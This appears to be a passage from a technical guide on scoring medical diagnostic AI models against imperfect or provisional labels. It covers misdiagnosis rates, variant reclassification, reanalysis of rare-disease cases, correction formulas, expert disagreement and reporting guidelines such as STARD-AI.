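| Disease at autopsy | People | First diagnosis | Correct diagnosis |
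|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 52 | 3.6 years | 3.8 years |
| Progressive supranuclear palsy | 53 | 3.5 years | 3.8 years |
| Lewy body disease | 29 | 3.3 years | 5.8 years |
| Frontotemporal lobar degeneration | 28 | 3.2 years | 4.7 years |
| Multiple system atrophy | 20 | 2.8 years | 4.7 years |
| Corticobasal degeneration | 10 | 4.1 years | 5.3 years |

A dataset that records diagnoses four years after onset would probably have many wrong labels for Lewy body disease and far fewer premature ones for Alzheimer's. The 2.5-year gap is a rough estimate because the Lewy body figures come from only 29 people, whose delays varied greatly.

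The reported delays are probably also too short. The study gives a time to correct diagnosis for ten people with corticobasal degeneration, but doctors correctly diagnosed only seven of the 20 people who had it. For some patients, the time presumably runs to their last diagnosis, which was still incorrect. Developers should store the time since onset with each label and check in the confirmed cases whether the error rate falls as the illness progresses.

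### How often laboratories reclassify variants

Genetic labels also change, and "variant of uncertain significance" is the most obviously provisional of them. Estimates of how often these variants are reclassified vary widely, partly because studies follow them for different lengths of time and partly because laboratories do not re-examine every variant.

*Distinct rates of VUS reclassification are observed when subclassifying VUS* (Bennett, Karbassi and colleagues, 2025) studied four laboratories that divide uncertain variants into subgroups by strength of evidence. According to a summary in CAP Today's *Molecular pathology selected abstracts*, 96.7% of variants kept their classification during the study, and none in the subgroup with the weakest evidence became pathogenic or likely pathogenic. A dataset should therefore keep the subgroup if the laboratory reports one.

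Low reclassification rates can also mean that few variants were reassessed. *Variant classification changes over time in the clinical molecular diagnostic laboratory setting* covers 8,075 variants of all classes that Ontario laboratories found between 2012 and 2022, mostly in hereditary cancer clinics. Only 7.2% changed class, but laboratories had reassessed only 23.7%. Of the 1,912 reassessed variants, 578 (30%) changed class. Laboratories may well have chosen to reassess the variants most likely to change, so 30% is probably too high for the rest.

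Most uncertain variants that are later reclassified turn out to be harmless. *The Case for Reanalyzing Variant Calls*, an article from the laboratory medicine association ADLM, describes a study of hereditary cancer tests from 2006 to 2016. The laboratory later reclassified a quarter of its uncertain results, but upgraded only about 9% of those reclassified, or roughly 2% of all uncertain results. In *Childhood outcomes of fetal genomic copy-number variants*, researchers rechecked 47 uncertain deletions and duplications an average of 5.5 years after a prenatal test. They downgraded 31, upgraded 4 and left 12 unchanged. A developer who counts uncertain variants as confirmed causes will therefore usually be wrong.

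*Reclassification of variants of uncertain significance by race, ethnicity, and ancestry* found that, among women at risk of breast cancer, reclassification took an average of 2.6 years for White participants and 3.3 years for Black and Asian participants. The difference was not statistically significant after adjustment for the testing laboratory and family history.

The new classification may then never reach the hospital record. Brotman Baty Institute's *Imprecision medicine*, a summary of a study of American health records, reports that at least 1.6% of the variant classifications in use were out of date. In 26 cases, the laboratory had updated ClinVar, a public archive of variant classifications, without telling the patient or doctor. Developers can find such changes by checking their variants against ClinVar if the dataset stores the exact variant.

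### Reanalysing unsolved cases

Laboratories can solve a previously unsolved case without a new test by searching the stored sequence again, because researchers keep linking more genes and variants to disease. Recent projects solved between 2% and 33% of their cases this way.

Microsoft's *Talos* describes an open-source program that does this automatically. In a validation group of nearly 1,100 patients, the program recovered 90% of the known diagnoses it was designed to find and flagged an average of 1.3 variants per patient for expert review. *Efficient reinterpretation of rare disease cases using Exomiser* (2024) covers a British whole-genome sequencing project. Two other studies come from Solve-RD, a European collaboration. *Solving patients with rare diseases through programmatic reanalysis of genome-phenome data* searched for variants already known to cause disease, and *Advancing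 the diagnosis of rare neuromuscular and neurological diseases* used a broader range of methods. The last study in the table, *Diagnostic yield of 1000 trio analyses with exome and genome sequencing*, reanalysed cases in which the laboratory had sequenced the patient and both parents.

| Study | Unsolved cases reanalysed | Newly solved |
|---|---|---|
| *Efficient reinterpretation of rare disease cases using Exomiser* | 24,015 | 463 (2%) |
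| *Solving patients with rare diseases through programmatic reanalysis of genome-phenome data* | 4,411 | 120 (2.7%) |
| Microsoft (Talos) | Almost 5,000 | 241 (5.1%) |
| *Advancing the diagnosis of rare neuromuscular and neurological diseases* | 3,788 families | 441 (11.6%) |
| *Diagnostic yield of 1000 trio analyses with exome and genome sequencing* | 97 | 32 (33%) |

The 33% figure is a poor estimate for a whole backlog of unsolved cases, because the laboratory reanalysed only about a tenth of its 1,000 trios, probably those where it had some reason to expect an answer. A range of 2–12% is more realistic for a large, unselected group. *Genetic testing for diagnosing neurodevelopmental disorders and epilepsy*, a meta-analysis, found about 10% for those conditions.

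Most flagged variants do not lead to a diagnosis. The Solve-RD search for known variants returned an average of 1.45 variants per case, or about 6,400 in total, and solved 120 cases, although others were still under investigation. A flagged variant is therefore a reason to investigate the patient but is not enough to assign a label.

### The OpenAI and Boston Children's Hospital study

OpenAI's *Using AI to help physicians diagnose rare genetic diseases affecting children* (2026) describes a study, published in NEJM AI in June 2026, that used a language model to reanalyze 376 cases specialists had failed to solve. For each case, researchers from OpenAI, Boston Children's Hospital and Harvard gave the company's o3 Deep Research model coded symptoms, some clinical notes and a table of the patient's rare variants, usually with data from both parents. The model then proposed a genetic explanation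 and cited evidence for it. Each case took about six to ten minutes, according to ABC News' *AI model helps some patients get diagnoses after years of uncertainty* (2026).

At least two team members reviewed each candidate and settled disagreements by consensus. A candidate counted as a diagnosis only if experts classified the variant as pathogenic or likely pathogenic, a certified clinical laboratory confirmed it, and the patient's doctors gave the family the result.

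| Group | Cases | Diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Neurodevelopmental conditions | 100 | 10 |
| Neuromuscular disease | 61 | 4 |
| Sudden unexpected death in childhood | 200 | 2 |
| Early psychosis | 15 | 2 |
| Total | 376 | 18 (4.8%) |

The 95% confidence interval for the total is about 3–7%, so the yield is similar to that of Talos, though the patients differed. Seven of the 18 were "rediscoveries", meaning that someone outside the research team had already made the diagnosis but the team had no record of it. That leaves 11 new diagnoses, or 2.9% of the cases. The rediscoveries show that even a specialist centre's list of unsolved cases can include solved ones.

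OpenAI says the study did not measure the false-positive workload, cost or clinicians' time. The closest figure comes from Alan Beggs, a co-author of the study, who said in OpenAI's *How AI Helps Solve Medical Mysteries at Boston Children's Hospital* (2026) that the model usually names two to six candidates per case, and that perhaps none of them is right. If that held for all 376 cases, experts had between about 750 and 2,250 candidates to consider for 18 diagnoses. This is not an error rate, because some of the unconfirmed candidates may still prove correct, but it shows why expert review and laboratory confirmation were necessary.

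The team first tried the model on solved cases. It found the right gene and variant in both of two runs for 48 of 51 patients with various rare conditions, and the correct diagnosis in both runs for 45 of 57 with neuromuscular disease. The team used these results to refine its instructions to the model, so they are not an independent test. Checking disagreements between the model and the labels can also reveal errors in the labels. In an early trial on 20 solved cases, the model seemed to get one wrong, but when co-author Catherine Brownstein and her colleagues rechecked the case, they found that the patient had two relevant variants and their own label listed only one.

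The reviewers could see the model's confidence scores, which helped them focus on the most promising candidates. This is sensible for finding diagnoses, but it means the study cannot show how many causes remain among the low-scoring suggestions. A developer who adds the 18 patients to a dataset should record that a model proposed the cause, and should not test that model on them. The study did not test newer models, which may find more causes.

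### Rules for provisional labels

A provisional label is a diagnosis or genetic result that is expected to change as evidence accumulates. Nearly all labels in a clinical dataset are provisional, so the developer needs rules for changing them.

1. **Date every label.** Record when someone made the diagnosis or classified the variant, and when the developer last checked it.
2. **Keep old versions.** Add a new entry instead of overwriting the old one, so that anyone can rebuild the dataset as it stood on a given day.
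3. **Freeze the test set.** Give the test labels a version number and score every model on the same version.
4. **Decide in advance what changes a label.** An autopsy, a biomarker result or a laboratory's reclassification can change one. A model's disagreement can prompt a test or a review, but nothing more.
5. **Treat "no variant found" as unknown.** Store the result with the date, the method and the genes tested.

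A hypothetical child's record might look like this:

| Date | Evidence | Gene label |
|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | Exome sequenced, no variant reported | Unknown |
| June 2022 | Reanalysis finds an uncertain variant in a gene that researchers linked to the condition in 2021 | Unknown, one candidate |
| May 2025 | Laboratory reclassifies the variant as likely pathogenic | Confirmed gene |

If the developer had entered "no genetic cause" in 2019, a model trained on the record would have learned that children with this appearance do not have a genetic disease. *One-Sided Matching Portal (OSMP)* points out that the method may have missed the variant, or that nobody may yet have linked it to disease. In one of the Boston psychosis cases, the cause was a deletion on chromosome 22 that was missing from the patient's variant table. The model inferred the deletion from a run of poor-quality readings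 and the child's symptoms, and further sequencing confirmed it.

In training, "unknown" means that the developer does not penalise the model for naming a gene that the test could have missed.

Freezing the test labels matters because a change in the labels can look like a change in the model. If reanalysis alters ten labels in a test set of 200, the same model's score can move by up to five percentage points. When enough labels have changed, the developer should release a second version of the test set and score the old models on it again. Bernhardt and colleagues recommend cleaning the test labels to an acceptable standard before putting any resources into the training labels. They also advise against including the model that picks cases for checking among the models being evaluated.

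The rules for choosing which cases to confirm and when to update a label must be the same for every case in the test set, whatever the model predicted. If the developer rechecks only the cases that the model appears to have got wrong, corrections can raise its score but never lower it, because mistakes that the model shares with the original doctors stay hidden.

Existing review schedules can guide how often to recheck provisional labels. ClinGen's expert panels aim to re-evaluate uncertain and likely pathogenic variants every two years, according to the review *The new frontier of newborn screening*. Kim and colleagues' hospital in Seoul reassesses its uncertain variants every three years. Automation allows much shorter intervals. The Australian laboratory VCGS says in *Automated reanalysis using Talos* that it will reanalyse data every month for eligible undiagnosed patients from 2019 onwards.

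Such programmes cover only patients without a diagnosis, so they can add gene labels but not withdraw them. A developer who relies on them should also recheck patients who already have a diagnosis, for example once a year against ClinVar, and change a patient's label back to "unknown" if the laboratory no longer considers the variant harmful.

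## Scoring a model against unconfirmed diagnoses

Freezing a test set makes scores comparable over time, but the scores can still mislead if many of the labels are wrong. In the Munich autopsies, doctors had been wrong about Alzheimer's disease in 64 of 455 people. They had diagnosed it in 34 who didn't have it and missed it in 30 who did. Of the rest, 102 were correctly diagnosed with the disease and 289 had neither the diagnosis nor the disease.

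If a model always identified the true pathology, a developer who had only the hospital diagnoses would measure its sensitivity as 75.0% (102 of the 136 people with an Alzheimer's label flagged) and its specificity as 90.6% (289 of the 319 others cleared). A model that copied the doctors' diagnoses would score 100% on both, although against the autopsies its sensitivity would be 77.3% and its specificity 89.5%.

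*Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) calls scores measured against an imperfect reference "apparent". A perfect model's apparent sensitivity equals the positive predictive value of the doctors' diagnosis, so it is lowest for the diseases whose diagnoses are most often wrong. Doctors were right in 7 of 17 diagnoses of corticobasal degeneration, so a perfect model would have an apparent sensitivity of 41% for that disease.

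A more realistic model has a true sensitivity and specificity of 90% and makes its errors independently of the doctors. Among the 136 people labelled with Alzheimer's, it flags 90% of the 102 who have the disease and 10% of the 34 who don't. That is 95.2 people on average, for an apparent sensitivity of 70.0%. Among the other 319, it gives a negative result for 90% of the 289 without the disease and 10% of the 30 with it, for an apparent specificity of 82.5%. The model's true sensitivity is almost 13 points higher than the doctors', but its apparent sensitivity is 30 points lower than that of a model that copies their diagnoses.

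### Correcting for known error rates

A developer who knows the doctors' error rates can run this calculation backwards. Let *s* be the doctors' sensitivity and *f* their false-positive rate, the share of people without the disease who receive the label. If *P* of *N* patients have the label, and *D* have the disease, then

*P* = *s* × *D* + *f* × (*N* − *D*), so *D* = (*P* − *f* × *N*) / (*s* − *f*).

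The same reasoning applies to the *F* patients whom the model flags. If *F*₁ of them have the label, the number who truly have the disease is (*F*₁ − *f* × *F*) / (*s* − *f*). Dividing this by *D* gives the model's true sensitivity:

(*F*₁ − *f* × *F*) / (*P* − *f* × *N*).

In the example, the model flags 151.1 people on average, 95.2 of them with the label, and *f* is 10.5%. The formula gives 79.3/88.1, or 90%. For specificity, let *m* be the share of Alzheimer's cases that the doctors miss. If the model clears *C* patients, *C*₀ of them without the label, and *Q* patients in all lack the label, the true specificity is

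(*C*₀ − *m* × *C*) / (*Q* − *m* × *N*),

which is 194.0/215.6, again 90%.

Sherwin (2022) derives an equivalent expression for *D* in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*. The sensitivity and specificity formulas are a form of the older Staquet correction. In *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021) compare this correction with Brenner's method. Both methods require the reference standard's own sensitivity and specificity.

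The derivation assumes that the doctors' error rates are the same among flagged patients as among everyone else with the same true disease. This assumption, called conditional independence, fails if the patients who confuse the doctors also confuse the model.

Even when independence holds, the result depends heavily on the error rates. The 95% confidence interval for the doctors' specificity in Munich is 85.6–92.6%. The upper end gives the model a corrected sensitivity of 82%, and the lower end gives an impossible 104%. The 53% false-positive rate from São Paulo makes *D* negative, a clear sign that the error rates came from the wrong population.

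A less obvious mismatch can arise within one population. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) analyses it for content moderation, where a language model's labels may be less accurate for posts that many people see. A correction based on error rates from a validation sample chosen for convenience will then be wrong. A clinic that confirmed only its easiest cases would have the same problem. In the same analysis, false positives dominate the bias when the target is rare, so a developer working on a rare disease should measure the labels' specificity especially carefully.

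### When the model repeats the doctors' mistakes

The bias can reverse when the model and the clinical diagnoses share errors. A model that misses 13 of the 132 people with Alzheimer's pathology and wrongly flags 32 of the 323 others again has a true sensitivity and specificity of 90%, but its apparent scores depend on which 45 people it gets wrong.

| Model | Sensitivity and specificity against autopsy | Against the doctors' diagnoses |
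|---|---|---|
| Always right | 100%, 100% | 75.0%, 90.6% |
| 90% accurate, never errs on the same people as the doctors | 90%, 90% | 65.4%, 80.6% |
| 90% accurate, independent errors | 90%, 90% | 70.0%, 82.5% |
| 90% accurate, errs only on people the doctors got wrong | 90%, 90% | 98.5%, 94.7% |
| Copies the doctors | 77.3%, 89.5% | 100%, 100% |

If their errors were independent, the model and the doctors would both be wrong about the same six or so people. The model's apparent scores exceed its true ones once the doctors share roughly 30 to 33 of its 45 errors. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) uses similar best and worst cases to show how much label errors alone can change a diagnostic model's score.

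With some references, a weaker correlation can be enough to make a test look more accurate than it is. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a hypothetical example in which the reference test detects half of all typhoid cases and never gives a false positive. A new test with a true sensitivity of 80% has an apparent sensitivity of 80% if the two tests' errors are independent, but 96% if their results have a correlation of 0.4 among infected patients. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* reports that independent errors commonly make a classifier look worse than it is, while strongly correlated errors make it look better.

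The correction formula makes the estimates less accurate when the model and the doctors make the same errors. For the model that errs only on people the doctors misdiagnosed, it gives a sensitivity of 134%, which a developer can at least see is impossible. If the model shared only 12 of its 45 errors with the doctors, the formula would give a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 93%, which are believable but inflated.

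A model trained on clinical diagnoses is likely to share many errors with clinicians because it is trained to reproduce their labels. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) found the same problem in a collection of 400,000 labelled documents, where the same labelling mistakes recur in the training, validation and test data. A model trained on the collection learns these mistakes and is confident about the wrong labels. High confidence and a high test score are therefore no evidence against shared errors.

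Training on confirmed labels removes this cause, but the model and the doctors may still have the same inadequate information. Vöglein and colleagues suggest that doctors mistook Lewy body disease for Alzheimer's because the two dementias usually look alike in the clinic. A model given only symptoms and memory scores would have the same difficulty, whatever its training labels.

Skin cancer can be used to test this second cause because a biopsy can settle the diagnosis. Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (*When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, 2026) trained five kinds of neural network on a large public collection of magnified skin images. All five misclassified the same 823 images, whereas chance would have produced about three at most. Of the 254 difficult images whose label source the team could trace, 245 had a diagnosis confirmed under the microscope.

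Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years' experience, then looked at 190 of the difficult images and 80 that every network had classified correctly. When a majority of them agreed on a diagnosis, it matched the label for 49 of 74 easy images (66%) but only 45 of 152 difficult ones (30%). They recognised none of the 14 basal cell carcinomas, a common skin cancer, among the difficult images.

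The networks cannot have learned these mistakes from the six dermatologists, so the images probably caused much of the overlap. Poor focus explains some of it. But with eight possible diagnoses, the networks and the doctors could both be wrong about an image and still give different answers. Only identical wrong answers inflate a score. The study also selected images based on the networks' failures, so its figures do not show how often errors coincide in ordinary patients.

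### Retesting only the disagreements

Developers often respond to doubtful labels by checking the cases where the model and the label disagree, a procedure called discrepant analysis. This misses errors that the model and the label share, and the Munich counts show how much that can matter.

For the 90%-accurate model with independent errors, the Munich data would contain about 97 disagreements. If autopsies settled all of them and the developer corrected the labels, the apparent sensitivity would rise from 70.0% to 92.3% and the apparent specificity from 82.5% to 91.0%. Both figures would be close to the true values, though slightly too high.

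The model that errs only on people the doctors misdiagnosed disagrees with the labels in just 19 cases. It is right in all 19, because its 45 errors agree with the doctors' diagnoses. After the correction, its measured sensitivity and specificity are both 100%, although the true values are still 90%. Its developer could truthfully report that autopsies had resolved every disagreement in the model's favour.

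Confirming a random sample of the agreements as well, and weighting the results by each patient's chance of selection, would expose the problem.

### Using a confirmed subset

The developer often cannot choose who gets the confirmatory test, because doctors have already ordered it for some patients. Begg and Greenes published a standard remedy in 1983. It groups patients by the model's output, finds the share with the disease among the tested patients in each group, and applies that share to the whole group. In an invented example, a model has scored 1,000 patients at a memory clinic, and some have had a scan that the developer accepts as the reference standard.

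| Model's output | Patients | Scanned | Alzheimer's on scan | Estimated cases in group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 300 | 200 | 160 (80%) | 240 |
| Not flagged | 700 | 70 | 14 (20%) | 140 |

Among scanned patients, sensitivity is 160/174, or 92%, and specificity is 56/96, or 58%. Doctors scanned most of the flagged patients and few of the others, so the sample includes few of the missed cases or correct negatives. For all 1,000 patients, estimated sensitivity is 240/380, or 63%, and estimated specificity is 560/620, or 90%.

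The method assumes that within each group, scanned and unscanned patients are equally likely to have the disease. If doctors scanned the 70 unflagged patients who worried them most, the rate among the other 630 might be 5% instead of 20%, and sensitivity would then be about 84%. Dividing the groups further by age or original diagnosis helps if those features explain which patients doctors scanned, but it can't correct for reasons nobody recorded, such as a remark from the patient's daughter.

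Prediction-powered inference, the family of methods behind POP-GWAS, can combine a small random sample of confirmed diagnoses with thousands of patients who have only a clinical diagnosis. Suppose a model agrees with the clinical diagnosis for 86% of 5,000 patients. In a random sample of 300 others with confirmed diagnoses, it agrees with the original clinical diagnosis for 255 (85%) and with the confirmed one for 235 (78.3%). Agreement with the clinical diagnosis therefore overstates accuracy by 6.7 points in the sample, and subtracting this from 86% gives an estimate of 79.3%. Unlike the correction formula, this method doesn't require the model's errors to be independent of errors in the clinical diagnoses, because the confirmed sample directly measures the gap between agreement and accuracy.

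Adding thousands of unconfirmed cases improves precision much more when the clinical labels are already good. If only 15 of the 300 clinical diagnoses were wrong, the 95% margin of error would be about 2.7 points, compared with 4.2 for the 300 confirmed patients alone. If 60 were wrong, adding the unconfirmed cases would widen the margin from 4.7 points to about 5.1. Giving those cases less weight would reduce it to about 4.4 at best.

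### Composite standards and latent class models

When no single test is good enough, researchers sometimes combine several into a composite reference standard with a fixed rule. They might count a patient as having Alzheimer's disease if either the doctor's diagnosis or a blood test is positive. Suppose that the blood test has a sensitivity and specificity of 90% and that its errors are independent of the doctors'. With the Munich error rates, the possible rules give:

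| Rule for an Alzheimer's label | Sensitivity of the label | Specificity of the label | Apparent scores of a perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 77.3% | 89.5% | 75%, 91% |
| Doctor or blood test | 97.7% | 80.5% | 67%, 99% |
| Doctor and blood test | 69.5% | 98.9% | 96%, 89% |

Which composite is better depends on the purpose. The "or" rule finds nearly every case but adds so many false ones that a third of its positive labels are wrong. The "and" rule gives reliable positive labels but misses more cases than the doctors do. Developers should choose the rule before they see the model's results, so that they can't pick the one that gives the model a better score. They should also leave out of the composite any test that the model receives as input, to avoid incorporation bias.

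In the typhoid example, shared errors raised the new test's apparent sensitivity from 80% to 96% against a single reference, but only from 52.5% to 53.2% against the composite. Both composite estimates were still far below the true sensitivity of 80%.

A latent class model uses several tests without a fixed rule. It treats the disease as an unobserved (latent) state and looks for the prevalence and error rates that best explain how often each combination of results occurs. With three tests, the chance that all are positive is

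*p* × *Se*₁ × *Se*₂ × *Se*₃ + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *Sp*₁) × (1 − *Sp*₂) × (1 − *Sp*₃),

where *p* is the prevalence. There are eight possible combinations of results, and their frequencies must add up to 100%, so the data supply seven independent numbers. The model has seven unknowns: the prevalence, three sensitivities and three specificities. It can therefore just be solved, but only by assuming that the tests err independently.

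Allowing for correlated errors adds unknowns that the data cannot determine. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* illustrates this problem with a colorectal cancer example in which one test is used twice alongside a reference. To make the model solvable, the review assumes that the test is equally accurate both times, that its errors are independent of the reference's, and that the reference never gives a false positive. The last assumption is reasonable for a recorded cancer diagnosis but would be wrong for a clinical diagnosis of Alzheimer's.

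The hidden state inferred by a latent class analysis may not be the disease. If two doctors and a model gave identical answers for all 455 people in Munich, the analysis would estimate that all three were 100% accurate and that 136 people had Alzheimer's. The data would not show that 64 people had been misdiagnosed. The method works better when the tests make errors for different reasons, as a memory test, a scan and a spinal-fluid test might.

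*The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco, 2016) derives the errors of all these approaches, including discrepant analysis, for different prevalences and degrees of dependence. Their web tool lets researchers see how a planned design would perform before they collect data.

### When the experts disagree

Some test sets have several expert opinions for each patient, which developers usually reduce to one label. Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues examine how much this matters in *Evaluating medical AI systems in dermatology under uncertain ground truth* (2023, revised April 2025). Dermatologists looked at photographs of skin conditions and gave differential diagnoses, ranked lists of the conditions they considered possible, choosing from 419 conditions.

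For one patient, six dermatologists gave these lists, with ties in brackets:

1. Pyogenic granuloma, then hemangioma, then melanoma
2. Angiokeratoma, then atypical nevus
3. Hemangioma, then (melanocytic nevus, melanoma, ecchymoses)
4. (Hemangioma, melanoma, skin tag)
5. Melanoma
6. Hemangioma, then melanoma, then melanocytic nevus

The usual method gives each dermatologist's first choice a weight of 1, the second 1/2 and the third 1/3, and divides the weight equally between tied conditions. Hemangioma, a growth of blood vessels, receives 1/2 + 1 + 1/3 + 1, or 2.83. Melanoma, a dangerous cancer, receives 2.33. Dividing each condition's weight by the total of 8.67 gives a distribution of 33% for hemangioma, 27% for melanoma and 40% for the other six combined. The test set then records only the top condition, hemangioma, as the correct answer.

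Stutz and colleagues keep the distribution and treat it as uncertain, because six other dermatologists might have produced a different one. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Draw 1,000 plausible distributions for each patient. A reliability setting controls how far they stray from the one calculated above.
2. In each draw, treat the condition with the highest probability as correct, and score the model.
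3. Average the scores, and report how much they vary between draws.

They also produced the distributions a second way, treating each dermatologist as picking conditions one at a time from those not yet named. For the patient above, the order of hemangioma and melanoma often changed between draws. A model that listed both conditions among its three suggestions was right in all of the draws, while one that did not list both was right in 70%.

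Across the whole test set, at a medium reliability setting, one model's top-three accuracy differed by up to 4 percentage points between draws. A gap that large can easily exceed the difference between two competing models. The usual method typically gave a higher score than the average over draws. When Stutz and colleagues also required the models to match the second and third most likely conditions, accuracy fell much further and the ranking of the models changed.

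The size of the adjustment depends on the reliability setting, and the study has no data that determine the correct setting. Stutz and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results over a range of settings when the right one is unclear. They also discussed some of the most uncertain cases with two dermatologists, who mostly blamed missing information or inconclusive photographs and only occasionally a careless answer. More opinions on the same photographs would not resolve the cases that lack information.

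Disagreement also affects models that return a set of possible answers. *Conformal Prediction Under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2023), a related study led by Stutz, calibrated such sets on skin diagnoses decided by vote. The sets should have included the experts' answer 72% of the time, but on average they fell 10% short. Eye2Gene's prediction sets avoid this particular problem because they were calibrated on genetic results instead of votes.

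*The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that when the answers in a test set are highly uncertain, an expert and a random labeller may score the same. For example, if specialists split evenly between two diagnoses, the majority label is close to a coin toss, and another specialist would match it about half the time, as would someone guessing between the two. Reporting scores separately for cases with high and low agreement makes this problem visible.

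### Why unanimous experts can be wrong

Stutz and colleagues' distributions, like soft labels based on votes, cannot reveal a mistake that all the experts make, because every draw then gives the same wrong answer. Experts may also disagree about a patient whose genetic test has settled the cause.

| | Experts agree | Experts disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Cause confirmed | Score against the confirmed cause | Score against the confirmed cause, and report the case as difficult |
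| Cause unconfirmed | The label may still be wrong for many patients | Score against a distribution, as agreement with experts |

The bottom-left cell is the most misleading because the problem isn't visible in the data. Cino and colleagues measured dermatologists' agreement on difficult images with kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The dermatologists' kappa was 0.275 with one another but only 0.08 with the labels. The two figures come from different versions of kappa, so the comparison is rough, but it still indicates that the experts partly agreed on wrong answers.

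Two other methods have the same limit. In *Discrepancy Ratio*, Daks, Lovchinsky and colleagues score a model by comparing how much it disagrees with the experts to how much the experts disagree with one another. They report that their models exceeded the best human experts on two medical imaging tasks. This means the models were closer to the experts' shared opinion, which is useful if that opinion is the target, but it isn't evidence that they identified more diseases correctly.

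*Assessing Diagnostic Tests* uses kappa, a measure of agreement, to correct sensitivity and specificity when both the new test and the reference depend on experts' interpretations. Without the correction, inconsistent readings make the test look less accurate than it is. But experts who consistently make the same mistake would have a high kappa, so the correction would be close to zero.

### What to report

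A developer who cannot confirm every case can still report how much a model's score depends on the labels. Suppose the developer tests a dementia model on 1,000 patients and grades their labels with the scheme used earlier for auditing datasets.

| Evidence for the label | Patients | Model matches the label |
|---|---|---|
| One specialist (grade 2) | 600 | 546 (91%) |
| Panel (grade 3) | 220 | 194 (88%) |
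| Biomarker or pathology (grade 4B or 4P) | 180 | 142 (79%) |
| All | 1,000 | 882 (88%) |

The headline figure of 88% mostly measures agreement with clinicians. On the 180 patients with confirmed diagnoses, the model scored 79% (95% confidence interval about 73–85%). This score could be lower because the clinical labels inflate the headline figure, or because doctors ordered confirmatory tests for patients who were harder to diagnose. Scoring the model against the original clinical diagnoses of the same 180 patients would help distinguish these explanations. If it matched 162 of those diagnoses (90%), the labels would explain most of the gap.

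A full report should include:

- **The target and the reference standard**, with the threshold for a positive result and the version of the criteria.
- **Results for each label grade**, as counts of correct and incorrect predictions and not only percentages.
- **The share of test patients with a confirmed cause.**
- **Who was not tested**, including their age, sex, ancestry, original diagnosis and model output, compared with the same details for those who were.
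- **Possible dependence** between the labels and the model, such as a shared scan or training labels from the same clinic.
- **A range for the true scores under plausible label error.**

The range in the last item can be calculated without assuming independence. In the Munich example, suppose the model flags 95 of the 136 people labelled positive and 56 of the other 319. An earlier study has shown that 34 of the positive labels and 30 of the negative ones are wrong, but not which ones. The model does best if all the wrong labels belong to people on whom it disagreed with the doctors, and worst if they all belong to people on whom it agreed.

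| Assumption about the wrong labels | True sensitivity | True specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case for the model | 46% | 72% |
| Independent errors | 90% | 90% |
| Best case for the model | 95% | 92% |

*Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* develops this approach formally and finds every combination of sensitivity and specificity that is consistent with the data and the reference's error rates. The range here is wide, and the worst case is unlikely for a model trained well on confirmed labels. If the model was trained on the same doctors' diagnoses, the independent estimate may be much too high. Confirming the cause in even a few dozen cases where the model and the doctors agree would help show which end of the range is more plausible.

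The main reporting standards cover part of this list. Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues (2025) consulted more than 240 people to extend a 2015 checklist for diagnostic studies, and published the result in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*. *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* has 40 numbered items, several of which concern labels.

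| What to report | Closest STARD-AI items | What they do not specifically request |
|---|---|---|
| Target and reference standard | 16a–c: the method, the reason for choosing it and its cut-offs | Whether the reference confirms the cause |
| Results by label grade | 12: who annotated the data; 30: results tabulated against the reference | Separate results when the evidence differs between patients |
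| Share confirmed, and who was not tested | 20: handling of missing results; 24: a patient flow diagram | A comparison of tested and untested patients |
| Dependence between labels and model | 17b: whether the reference assessors saw the model's results | Whether the model learned from the same clinicians |
| Range under label error | 31: confidence intervals; 33: sources of bias and uncertainty | A numerical range for label error |

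A confidence interval describes the uncertainty from testing a limited number of patients, so it can be narrow even when the score is badly biased. *AUDIT-AI*, a study protocol that maps its methods to the STARD-AI guideline, lists 14 new items and four revised ones, none of which is about the reference standard. A study can therefore follow STARD-AI completely and still report little more about its reference standard than the 2015 checklist required.

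TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 guideline for prediction models, calls for researchers to report how and when they assessed the outcome, and whether they did so consistently across social groups. Such reporting would reveal the unequal access to genetic testing seen in Baltimore. *Defining a Multi-Omic, AI-Enabled Stool Screening Paradigm for Colorectal Cancer* recommends TRIPOD+AI for a model's development and internal validation, the STARD checklist for comparisons between tests, and PROBAST+AI for judging the risk of bias. A dementia or gene-prediction study could sensibly use all three and also report results by label grade and the range of results under label error, since none of the three replaces these.

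The US Food and Drug Administration's 2007 statistical guidance on diagnostic tests is stricter about wording. It reserves "sensitivity" and "specificity" for comparisons with a reference standard, meaning the best available method for establishing whether a patient has the condition. For other comparisons, it recommends "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement". It also advises against estimating accuracy from labels revised by discrepant analysis. Under this guidance, the developer of the model that copied the Munich doctors could report 100% agreement with clinical diagnoses, but not 100% sensitivity for Alzheimer's disease.
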